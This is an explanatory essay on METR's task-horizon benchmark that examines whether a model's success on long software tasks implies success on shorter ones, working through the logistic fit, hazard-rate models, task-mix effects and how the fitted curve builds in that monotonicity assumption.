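# Does success on long tasks imply success on shorter ones? The monotonicity assumption in task-horizon benchmarks

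## How a task horizon is measured

A task-horizon benchmark measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known one. A typical result is roughly that a model completes half of the tasks that take a person four hours. Should we expect the same model to complete at least half of the tasks that take ten minutes?

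Inferring success on shorter tasks from success on long ones assumes monotonicity, meaning that a model's average success rate never rises as tasks get longer. Most people would make this inference, and the benchmark's statistical method leads to the same conclusion, but the four-hour result does not establish the assumption. How much the assumption matters, and whether the data could show that it fails, depends on how METR picks its tasks, times people on them and reduces the results to one number.

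### Tasks and human times

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put together 170 tasks from three suites, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Example | Where the human time comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password | METR employees, timed in a custom web app |
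| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) | Contracted professionals; researchers' estimates for 21 tasks |
| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours | Repair a language model with scrambled embeddings, the numbers that stand for its words | A fixed rating of 8 hours |

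A ten-minute task in this collection might be the easiest meaningful step of a real project, such as configuring a common software package. The shortest tasks that could stand alone as paid work take about an hour. Most SWAA tasks take between 2 and 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so the suites contain few tasks in between. The 66 SWAA tasks also come from only five task families (groups of similar tasks, on which a model's results tend to be correlated), compared with 46 for HCAST. The benchmark's evidence about very short tasks therefore comes from five kinds of question.

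To measure how long tasks take humans, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same environment as the AI models and earned bonuses for success and speed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work, and rated each task by the geometric mean of its successful completion times. If two people need 20 and 80 minutes, the geometric mean is 40 minutes, while the ordinary average is 50. Completion times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the geometric mean keeps one slow person from dominating the rating. When a task had no successful timing, researchers estimated its time from trial runs and similar tasks.

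Human completion time is an unreliable measure of task length for both short and long tasks. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Some "ten-minute" tasks may therefore contain only three minutes of actual work. On the longest tasks, fewer than half of the human attempts often succeed, and discarding the failures probably makes those tasks look shorter than they are. One of the paper's main authors later wrote, in a METR note on the method's limits, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

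Human completion time also leaves out the expertise a task requires. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, podcast host Daniel Filan pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who can do them, but far fewer people can do the second. Rein, a co-author of the paper, replied that METR wants to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he conceded that this remains an open area. Tasks that take humans the same time can differ a great deal in difficulty for a model, so any comparison between short and long tasks is partly a comparison between kinds of task.

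### From runs to a curve

METR connects each model to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. The original study ran each model about eight times on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which uses six runs and limits time and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Human reviewers also check suspicious runs for cheating.

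METR then scores each run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For the rest, METR sets a threshold. On HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the human professionals were also trying to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A model that completes most of a long task but misses the threshold gets no credit.

Averaging the passes gives the success curve, a model's average success rate as a function of human time. It does fall with length in the coarse view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in early 2025, passed every SWAA task, 58% of HCAST and 4% of RE-Bench. To get a single number out of such data, METR fits a logistic curve:

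p = σ( β · (log₂ h − log₂ t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the human time of the task. The fit finds two parameters for each model, h and β. The horizon h is the human time at which the model succeeds half the time, because at t = h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The slope β is the amount by which the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p), drops each time the human time doubles, so a larger β means success falls faster as tasks get longer.

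That reading of β depends on taking logarithms of time to base 2, but Kwa and colleagues write "log" without a base. The choice of base changes the value of β but not the fitted curve. A slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes about 0.87 with natural logarithms, so a slope is hard to interpret unless its base is given.

The fit also gives less weight to each task from a large family. Each task in a family of n tasks has weight 1/√n, so a family of sixteen has the same total weight as four independent tasks.

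A model with h at 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling has an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. An 80% success rate is odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. At 0.6 per doubling, 60 minutes has to be halved 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, times to reach those odds. The same calculation in the other direction gives a 20% horizon of about five hours. A slope of 0.6 is ordinary, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes of roughly 0.54 to 0.69.

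For a model with a four-hour horizon and this slope, the formula predicts success on about 94% of ten-minute tasks. This prediction depends as much on the shape of the curve as on any ten-minute tasks the model attempted, and Fithian (2026) disputes that shape in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

Even where a model's average success rate is 50%, its success rate can differ widely from task to task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeds on around a third, always fails on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. So a model's average success rate can change smoothly with task length even if the model fails particular short tasks every time.

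### Common misreadings

The four hours in a four-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people. They are often misread as how long a model can work unattended. The model's own effort, measured in tokens, steps or minutes, is a separate quantity, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A series of short tasks also doesn't count as a long one. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

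A model's 50% horizon does not show that it can be trusted with every shorter task. In a note for METR, the main author explicitly rejects that reading, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. For the model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve reaches 98% only at tasks of about 40 seconds, so the model could be too unreliable for most ten-minute jobs even if monotonicity held perfectly. Even the 40-second figure deserves little trust. By the note's estimate, measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones among them.

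A horizon also depends on the kind of work and on who is timed. According to the same note, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The people METR times start each task without prior context, as new hires would, and this can greatly change the task's measured length. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a few real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One issue asked for simple comments in ten files. The maintainers needed less than five minutes, and three AI models failed to complete it in 30 runs. Measured by the maintainers' time, the models seem to have failed a very short task. But a contractor spent 93 minutes on it, and it was not unusual for models of the time to fail tasks of that length. The choice of whom to time can therefore make a model appear to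 do better on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

Automatic scoring further narrows the range of tasks in the benchmark, and developers also use it to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers may reward speed or brevity as well as a correct answer. Since any task with an automatic score can be used for training, models may get more practice at benchmark-like work than at messier work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI that models manage much shorter tasks there than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. This argument is about which tasks the benchmark contains, and it doesn't establish how success varies with length among either the benchmark tasks or the companies'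 internal ones.

### Where the idea comes from

Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with the idea of comparing AI with time-limited people. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) proposed replacing the single threshold of "artificial general intelligence" with a scale. A t-AGI is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat those experts at looking up facts or answering questions about a short text, a one-hour AGI at problem sets and most white-collar tasks, and a one-month AGI at tasks such as founding a startup or writing a large piece of software.

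Ngo also predicted, without offering data, that for any t, the first 100t-AGIs will be far better than any human on tasks that take only time t. If t is ten minutes, 100t is nearly 17 hours, so the first system to beat most experts at 17-hour tasks should be far better than any human at ten-minute ones. This is a much stronger claim than monotonicity, which only rules out a drop in success on shorter tasks. Ngo's scale is also more demanding than METR's measure, because a model can have a 17-hour horizon by passing half of the 17-hour tasks in a software benchmark, without beating most experts at most cognitive work.

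A reader of the post objected that what a task involves matters more than how long it takes. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing a month of original research on a new laser sensor are both one-month tasks, but he thought language models might soon be able to do the first and might never be able to do the second. Ngo answered that he did not expect AI to become capable of all one-month tasks at the same time, only at times closer together than one would otherwise think.

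### Current values

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models (METR, 2026). Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. In March, it corrected a mistake in the fit's regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary compilation, lists the corrected horizons as about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more.

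When METR added that last model to its chart, it also added a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." To place a 50% horizon at 20 hours, METR needs many tasks of about that length that the model passes about half the time, and it has few. METR (2026) had already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report. Margins of error were also wide for horizons well below 16 hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

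*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, contains METR's next round of measurements. The update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The horizons given above and the 16-hour warning predate this update.

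## What the assumption says and why it might hold

"A model that can do long tasks can do short ones" is easy to agree with, partly because it can mean several different things. Four of its meanings matter for task-horizon benchmarks:

- Monotonicity: over a stated set of tasks, a model's average success rate never rises as human time increases.
- Task-by-task monotonicity: a model that solves one task in the set also solves every shorter one.
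- The parts claim: a model that solves a task can also solve each part of that task on its own.
- The ranking claim: of two models, the one with the longer horizon also does better on short tasks.

METR's success curve requires only monotonicity. People who use the results often rely on one of the other claims, and evidence for one claim is not always evidence for another.

Task-by-task monotonicity is stricter than monotonicity. If a model solves every task up to some length and none longer, its average success can't rise with length. But the average can also fall without such a cutoff. A model that solves eight of ten 10-minute tasks and five of ten 2-hour tasks has a falling average, yet it fails two short tasks while solving five much longer ones.

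Real models sometimes fail shorter tasks and solve longer ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved no tasks between two and four hours long, yet Kwa and colleagues found that the same model succeeded 4% of the time on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks. A rise from 0% to 4% on a handful of tasks could be chance, so it is weak evidence against monotonicity, but a single solved eight-hour task is enough to refute the task-by-task version. Length doesn't separate solved from unsolved tasks at the short end either. In METR's test on issues from its own code repository, a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in five runs on one issue and zero across eleven runs on another, though both issues took maintainers five minutes.

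The parts claim compares a task with pieces of itself, so it can hold or fail regardless of the average. A model might write a working program in one go but be unable to finish a half-written version of it, even though a person would have passed through that stage. Inferring success on the whole from success on the parts is no safer. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) calls absurd the argument that an AI able to do every one-second task could automate the entire economy because every job splits into one-second pieces. The pieces of a job depend on context from one another, and splitting the job makes it hard to tell which piece caused a failure.

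A separate idea is that a model does better on a given task when it spends more effort. Kwa and colleagues found that the models they studied did better with larger token budgets, though most stopped improving far below the limit. This result compares different budgets on the same task, so it doesn't show how success differs between short and long tasks.

### Two falling curves can cross

The ranking claim can fail even when monotonicity holds for both models. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 per doubling, while model B has a horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.4. METR's logistic formula then gives these success rates:

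| Human time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 98% | 91% |
| 24 minutes | 79% | 79% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 69% |
| 240 minutes | 12% | 50% |

B's 50% horizon is four times A's, but A does better on every task shorter than about 24 minutes. Their 80% horizons are nearly equal, at 23 minutes for A and 22 for B. At 95% reliability, A's horizon is about 8 minutes and B's is only about a minute and a half. A is therefore the better choice for short, routine jobs, despite its shorter 50% horizon.

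The crossing point follows from setting the two log-odds equal:

log₂ t* = (β_A · log₂ h_A − β_B · log₂ h_B) / (β_A − β_B)

Here t* is the human time at which the models do equally well. Each model's log-odds form a straight line in log₂ t, and two straight lines with different slopes always cross exactly once. Nothing in METR's procedure prevents this, since METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fit estimates each model's horizon and slope independently. (Giving all models one shared slope would rule crossings out.)

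Whether a crossing matters depends on where it falls. If the slopes were 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, with the same horizons as before, the curves would cross at about 3.5 seconds, where both models succeed more than 99% of the time, so the crossing would make little practical difference. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models have slopes below 0.25, because human time then predicts success too weakly for a horizon to mean much. Slopes of 1 and 0.4 are both above that threshold, but they are much further apart than slopes on METR's own tasks, which are usually close to 0.6. So the ranking claim is probably a decent rule of thumb for models with similar slopes, but it needs checking for models whose slopes differ a lot.

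### Why success should fall with length

Long tasks usually take more steps than short ones, and each step is a chance to fail. If every step must succeed and the steps fail independently, the probability of completing a task is the product of the probabilities of completing each step. A model that completes each ten-minute step 89% of the time would then complete a one-hour task of six such steps only about half the time.

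Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this into a model with a single parameter. He borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If the hazard stays constant for each minute of human time, success decays like a radioactive element:

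S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

S(t) is the success rate on tasks of human time t, and T is the half-life, which equals the 50% horizon. A model with a half-life of 60 minutes succeeds on 84% of 15-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 50% at one hour becomes 25% at two. Dividing a task into parts that must all succeed doesn't change the overall chance of success, so an hour-long task has the same chance as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed.

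This offers a simple explanation for why a model that can do a day's work can't just do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The exponential model also predicts that 80% horizons are 0.32 times as long as 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured ratio was about 0.25 (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close given the noise. He judged by eye that the exponential fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did, and left a formal comparison to others.

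People don't fit the constant-hazard model. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% on tasks lasting an hour and a half and still above 20% on tasks lasting twelve hours. A constant hazard would put the twelve-hour rate below 1%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but he halves the success rate each time task length doubles instead of squaring it, so the gap is wider than he reported.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human data might mix people of different ability.

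Hamilton (2026) then re-analysed METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard change as the task goes on. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

The hazard is constant when the shape parameter κ equals 1 and falls as the task continues when κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. He warns that with so little data the two parameters are hard to estimate separately. The result still persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all.

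For a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Curve | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (κ = 1) | 99% | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 94% | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 | 86% | 66% | 50% | 31% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 97% | 77% | 50% | 23% |

Success falls with length in every row. A falling hazard only makes success fall more slowly on long tasks, so Hamilton's result is consistent with monotonicity. It is also another example of crossing curves. Ord points out that if people and models had the same 50% horizon, people would do better than models on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

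We can't yet tell from the data which curve is right. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for the other seven. The curves differ most on very easy tasks, where Ord says the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart there would take more than ten thousand tasks. Results for individual models are also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected its κ to be unusually low, like a person's. He was puzzled to find that its estimated κ was ordinary. METR's fit might be part of the explanation. METR (2026) cautions that its two-parameter curve can't fit the easy and hard ends separately, so a model that improves on its hardest tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

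### What a falling hazard might mean

METR's data record whether each run succeeded, and the curves compare different tasks of different lengths. Neither shows when in a run the model failed, so κ below 1 doesn't establish that a model becomes more reliable as it works through a task, although Hamilton reads it this way.

In his original paper, Ord also suggests another explanation, that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of work. Suppose half of the tasks at every length have a half-life of 15 minutes and half have a half-life of 240 minutes. The average success rate is 73% at 15 minutes and 25% at four hours. If a constant hazard had produced the 73%, success at four hours would be below 1%. The overall hazard therefore seems to fall, even though it stays constant within every task, because the successes at long lengths come mostly from the easier tasks.

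GPT-5's consistent passes and consistent failures on tasks near its horizon suggest that this kind of variation between tasks is large. If every run were close to a coin toss, GPT-5 would pass all six runs on only a few percent of these tasks, but it does so on about a third. The failures look more like missing skills than random slips. That is still a reason to expect success to fall with length, because a longer task needs more skills and is more likely to need one the model lacks.

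There are other plausible reasons for long tasks to be harder. They may be less well defined and need more judgement. They may need specialised knowledge, such as how to attack a particular kind of encryption. Long runs can also be unfamiliar to a model, since its training probably included far more short tasks than long ones, and a model that sees its own earlier mistakes may make more. And long tasks require a model to divide up its time and drop approaches that aren't working. Kwa and colleagues saw some of these failures when they read unsuccessful runs. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by an early version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too soon.

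These explanations don't all support monotonicity equally well. Vagueness and specialised knowledge are properties of the tasks, so they may correlate with length in METR's collection but not in another. Accumulated mistakes and bad time management depend on how many steps the model takes, which need not match how long a person takes.

### Where these reasons stop

The time a task takes a person partly reflects how many actions that person needs. METR notes that AI agents usually take fewer actions than people, because they often write code in one attempt and need to look up less. A task might take a person four hours because of the reading and debugging, most of which a model may skip. The model would then need fewer steps than the human time suggests, and possibly fewer than on some thirty-minute task that it has to work through by trial and error.

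The chain argument also assumes that one failed step ruins the whole task. Kwa and colleagues say that very few of their tasks penalize single mistakes, and that newer models are much better at recovering from them. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of step right 70% of the time. It will pass a short test of one such step 70% of the time if it can submit only once and gets no feedback. A longer task might have two such steps, each with an error message that lets the model notice a failure and try once more. If the second try is as good as the first, the model completes each step 91% of the time and the whole task 83% of the time, so the feedback makes the longer task easier than the short one. METR's suites differ somewhat in this way. Models answered the SWAA questions through a simple prompt, but on longer tasks they worked in a loop where they could run commands and see the results.

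The short tasks in a benchmark are also rarely parts of the long ones. Kwa and colleagues describe an eight-hour task that consists of speeding up a financial testing tool by writing code for a graphics processor. Their shorter examples include looking up a fact on Wikipedia (one minute) and fixing the input files for a molecular simulation (nine minutes). A model could do the eight-hour task without being able to do either of the others. METR designed the SWAA questions to represent small actions that occur in longer work, but the questions are not steps taken from particular long tasks. According to the chain argument, a task is harder than its own parts. Extending this to monotonicity requires assuming that unrelated short tasks are about as easy as those parts. Testing a model on long tasks and on pieces cut from those same tasks would avoid this assumption.

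Some critics doubt that time measures difficulty at all. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critique of METR's benchmark, compares Claude Shannon's discovery of information theory, which took about five years, with Roald Amundsen's voyage through the Northwest Passage, which took about three. It would be strange to call the voyage three fifths as hard. This is a good objection to a universal scale of difficulty, but a weaker one to a claim about averages over a collection of software tasks, where success does fall with length even though tasks of equal length differ widely.

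The assumption is also more likely to hold because METR doesn't count a batch of short jobs as one long task. The same rule excludes searching ten million words of text for a few items, which would take a person a very long time but which many copies of a model could do in parallel. If such tasks were included, models might do well on some of the longest tasks, and the success curve could turn upward.

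### How the mix of tasks can reverse the average

If success falls with length within every kind of task, and the mix of tasks is the same at every length, then average success also falls with length. But the mix often changes with length, and then average success can rise even though success within each kind of task falls.

Suppose a benchmark contains two kinds of task. The model is bad at kind X and good at kind Y, and it does worse on longer tasks of both kinds:

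| | Kind X | Kind Y | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 20% success, 50% of tasks | 95% success, 50% of tasks | 57.5% |
| Long tasks | 10% success, 10% of tasks | 80% success, 90% of tasks | 73% |

The short average is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 95% = 57.5%, and the long average is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 80% = 73%. From short to long tasks, success falls by 10 points on X and by 15 points on Y, but the average rises by 15.5 points because most of the long tasks are Y, the easier kind. If the long tasks were also half X and half Y, their average would be 45%. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox.

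Monotonicity concerns the average over a stated set of tasks, so it fails in this benchmark. But someone with a long task of kind Y would still be right to expect the model to do better on a shorter task of kind Y. The 73% doesn't justify expecting at least 73% on short tasks in general, because half of those are of kind X.

The mix of tasks in METR's suite changes with length, and Kwa and colleagues report a jump in success rates between the SWAA questions and the longer HCAST tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that one band of lengths consists mostly of cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks. Longer tasks also tend to be "messier". Kwa and colleagues scored HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features of messy real-world work, such as a changing environment or irreversible mistakes. Very few short tasks scored high for messiness, and each additional feature was associated with a success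 rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length.

Messiness has the opposite effect from the one in the example with X and Y. It makes long tasks harder, so part of the fall in METR's success curve may come from messiness rather than length. A different benchmark could err the other way if its long tasks come only from fields where a program can check the answer, and models train heavily in those fields. Its long tasks would then be mostly of the kind that models do well.

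### What people use the assumption for

People most often use a horizon to infer that a model can do all shorter tasks. Ho asked why, if AI could do most one-hour tasks, people were still writing their own emails, which mostly take far less than an hour. He answered that METR's horizons came from software tasks, that half of the attempts at the horizon fail, and that writing an email often depends on conversations and preferences that the model doesn't know about. Only the failure rate is compatible with monotonicity over all work. Because of the other two reasons, a model could do well on hour-long software tasks and badly on five-minute emails.

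Forecasts also rely on the assumption. Kwa and colleagues extrapolate to an AI with a one-month horizon (167 working hours), and think AI will probably do a substantial share of AI research and development once horizons reach tens of hours. Research includes tasks of many lengths. An AI that could do week-long projects but often failed at ten-minute tasks would still need people for the short ones, and might speed up research much less than its horizon suggests.

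Researchers can also use the assumption to fill gaps in the data. Kwa and colleagues couldn't run GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in METR's agent scaffold. They gave it a score of zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task because GPT-3, a far more capable model, scored zero on those tasks. This inference is similar to the ranking claim, applied to long tasks. It is safe here, and they found that removing the zeros had a negligible effect on the results.

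A riskier use of the assumption is to infer failure on long tasks from failure on short ones. This is the contrapositive of the assumption, so it is true whenever the assumption is true. It is attractive because long tests take a lot of compute and time. METR gave models about 8 million tokens for each task in late 2025, according to David Rein in the AXRP interview, and a full evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. With this inference, evaluators could skip the long tests for any model that fails a quick set of short questions.

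*The “Length” of “Horizons”* gives an example of this reasoning. It is sceptical that simple and advanced skills lie on one scale, but still considers it reasonable to guess that models that can't work out how to use a computer cursor also can't improve themselves recursively. This may be a fair guess about the order in which abilities will arrive, but failing with a cursor only rules out tasks that need one. Models reached horizons of an hour or more on METR's original tasks, none of which required a mouse, while remaining far weaker at visual computer use. A short cursor test would therefore have badly underestimated what those models could do in software.

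Even within one benchmark, the reliability of the contrapositive depends on which version of monotonicity it assumes. Failing one short task is weak evidence about any particular long task, because task-by-task monotonicity is false. A low average on short tasks limits the average on long ones only if monotonicity holds for that mix of tasks. In the example with kinds X and Y, the model scores 57.5% on the short tasks and 73% on the long ones. An evaluator who skipped the long tests for any model scoring below 60% on the short ones would not have discovered the higher score. If the long tasks tested for dangerous abilities, the evaluator would have missed those abilities.

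## How the fitted curve builds the assumption in

METR's logistic curve, with its horizon h and slope β, falls at every length as long as the slope is positive. If a model does worse on 20-minute tasks than on two-hour ones, the fit may flatten or may miss the data, but it can't show a rise in that range. (A negative slope would make the curve rise everywhere. In practice, models pass most of the shortest questions and fail many of the longest tasks, which keeps the slope positive.)

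### What the fit keeps from the data

METR's procedure picks the h and β that maximise the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed results are under the curve. METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions gives the formula. For tasks with human times tᵢ, weights wᵢ and observed success rates Sᵢ, it is:

log L = Σ wᵢ · [ Sᵢ · log pᵢ + (1 − Sᵢ) · log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ is the curve's prediction for task i. Since log pᵢ − log(1 − pᵢ) equals β · (log₂ h − log₂ tᵢ), the same quantity can be rearranged as:

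log L = β · log₂ h · Σ wᵢSᵢ − β · Σ wᵢSᵢ · log₂ tᵢ + Σ wᵢ · log(1 − pᵢ)

The last sum depends on the tasks and the two parameters but not on the model's results. The results affect the fit only through the weighted number of successes and the weighted sum of the log human times of those successes. Two models with the same totals get the same curve, even if they solved different tasks.

Suppose three models each attempt ten tasks at each of five lengths:

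| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 15 minutes | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Success at 30 minutes | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Success at 1 hour | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Success at 2 hours | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Success at 4 hours | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Fitted slope per doubling | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 23 minutes | 23 minutes | about 1 minute |

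P's success falls steadily, and the fitted curve stays within about 3 points of it. Q succeeds five times as often at two hours as at one hour, yet its fitted curve is identical to P's and is 40 points too high at one hour. R also has a reversal, but its successes are on longer tasks on average, so its curve is much flatter, falling from 62% at 15 minutes to 38% at four hours. Someone who saw only the fitted numbers could notice that R was unusual but could not tell Q from P.

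The fitted curve fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results badly. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the model succeeded about 60% of the time (give or take 15 points) on tasks of one to two hours and never on tasks of two to four hours, yet its fitted 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. A logistic curve can only decline gradually, so it can't match the sudden drop in success after two hours. It runs below the 95% confidence intervals for both the 30-to-60-minute and one-to-two-hour bands.

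The model's zero success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks is a misfit rather than a clear reversal, and it may not mean much. The model's 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.7, so the curve predicts roughly 25% success in the middle of that band. The band had six tasks, and a model with an independent 25% chance of success on each would fail all six about one time in six. Most of the tasks came from cybersecurity contests, so their results are probably correlated, which makes a complete failure more likely still. According to the post, Anthropic may have avoided training the model on cybersecurity because the skill can be misused, but this is a guess.

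### How far total accuracy fixes the horizon

The same post also reproduced METR's exponential trend without using data on which tasks each model solved. It estimated horizons from each model's overall accuracy on HCAST and the distribution of task lengths, with the slope fixed at 0.7. The post says that, as far as this calculation is concerned, a model "could be wrong on the short ones, and right on the long ones".

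Once the slope is fixed, the total of the log human times for solved tasks doesn't affect which horizon h maximizes the likelihood, so only the number of successes matters. METR's fit leaves the slope free, which gives some protection because a model that solved only the long tasks would get a very flat or negative slope. But METR's well-known chart plots horizons against release dates and doesn't show slopes.

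Small gains in accuracy also produce large gains in horizon. METR's tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, or about 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across these doublings, each would hold about 6% of them, so a gain of 6 percentage points in accuracy would roughly double the horizon, whichever tasks the gain came from. One commenter on the post gave similar figures: Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% to GPT-5's 70% and had about double its horizon.

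The post also warns that developers could exploit this. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, and their topics are public, so training on a few of those topics could raise a model's horizon noticeably. The longer horizon would look like a general gain, even though the model might be no better at shorter tasks of other kinds.

A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the logistic curve isn't responsible for the exponential trend, because a straight line in log time also produces it. They attributed the trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a log scale and models' scores on them improving at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter had estimated horizons using only tasks close to each length. The trend was similar, but the confidence intervals were wider because this method leaves out the results at distant lengths that the logistic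 fit also uses to locate the 50% point.

These are good defences of the trend, which was the post's main target, but they do little to support monotonicity. If accuracy alone can reproduce the horizons, the horizons can't show that success falls with length. The METR employee added that the longer tasks are quite consistently harder for models, but that claim needs separate evidence.

Average success does tend to fall as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues averaged success over all models and found that the time a task takes humans explained 83% of the variation between tasks. The post suggested that this might depend on the very short SWAA questions. A commenter removed them and found almost the same decline, 7.6 points per doubling of human time instead of 7.2, but human time now explained only 51% of the variation. The rank correlation, which measures how consistently success falls with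 length without assuming a straight line, weakened from −0.90 to −0.71. Someone involved in building SWAA replied that a narrower range of lengths always lowers the share explained, even when the trend is real, and that METR had added the short questions partly for this reason.

So longer tasks are generally harder for models, even without the one-second to 30-second questions. But with a rank correlation of −0.71, success could still rise with task length over part of the range. The correlation also describes an average over many models, so one model could have a reversal that the others don't.

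### Why failing short tasks can lengthen the horizon

In a March note, METR tested how much the short tasks affect the fit by changing every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This could only raise the model's success rate, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

Each failure adds a penalty of −ln(1 − p) to the negative log-likelihood, where p is the predicted chance of success. The penalty is about 0.7 if the curve predicts 50%, and about 6.9, ten times as much, if it predicts 99.9%. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there add a large penalty.

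A flatter curve can reduce that penalty because it gives occasional failures on short tasks a higher probability. Opus 4.6's two horizons imply a slope of about 0.4 on the real data and about 0.65 on the altered data. For a one-minute task, the flatter curve predicts failure about 2% of the time, against about 0.3% for the steeper one.

Flattening the curve then moves the horizon. If h stays fixed, a flatter curve predicts fewer successes on tasks shorter than h and more on tasks longer than h. At the best fit, the weighted number of predicted successes must equal the weighted number observed. Most of METR's tasks are shorter than 12 hours, so flattening Opus 4.6's curve with h fixed would predict too few successes overall, and the fit increases h to compensate. Few results on long tasks limit this increase, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

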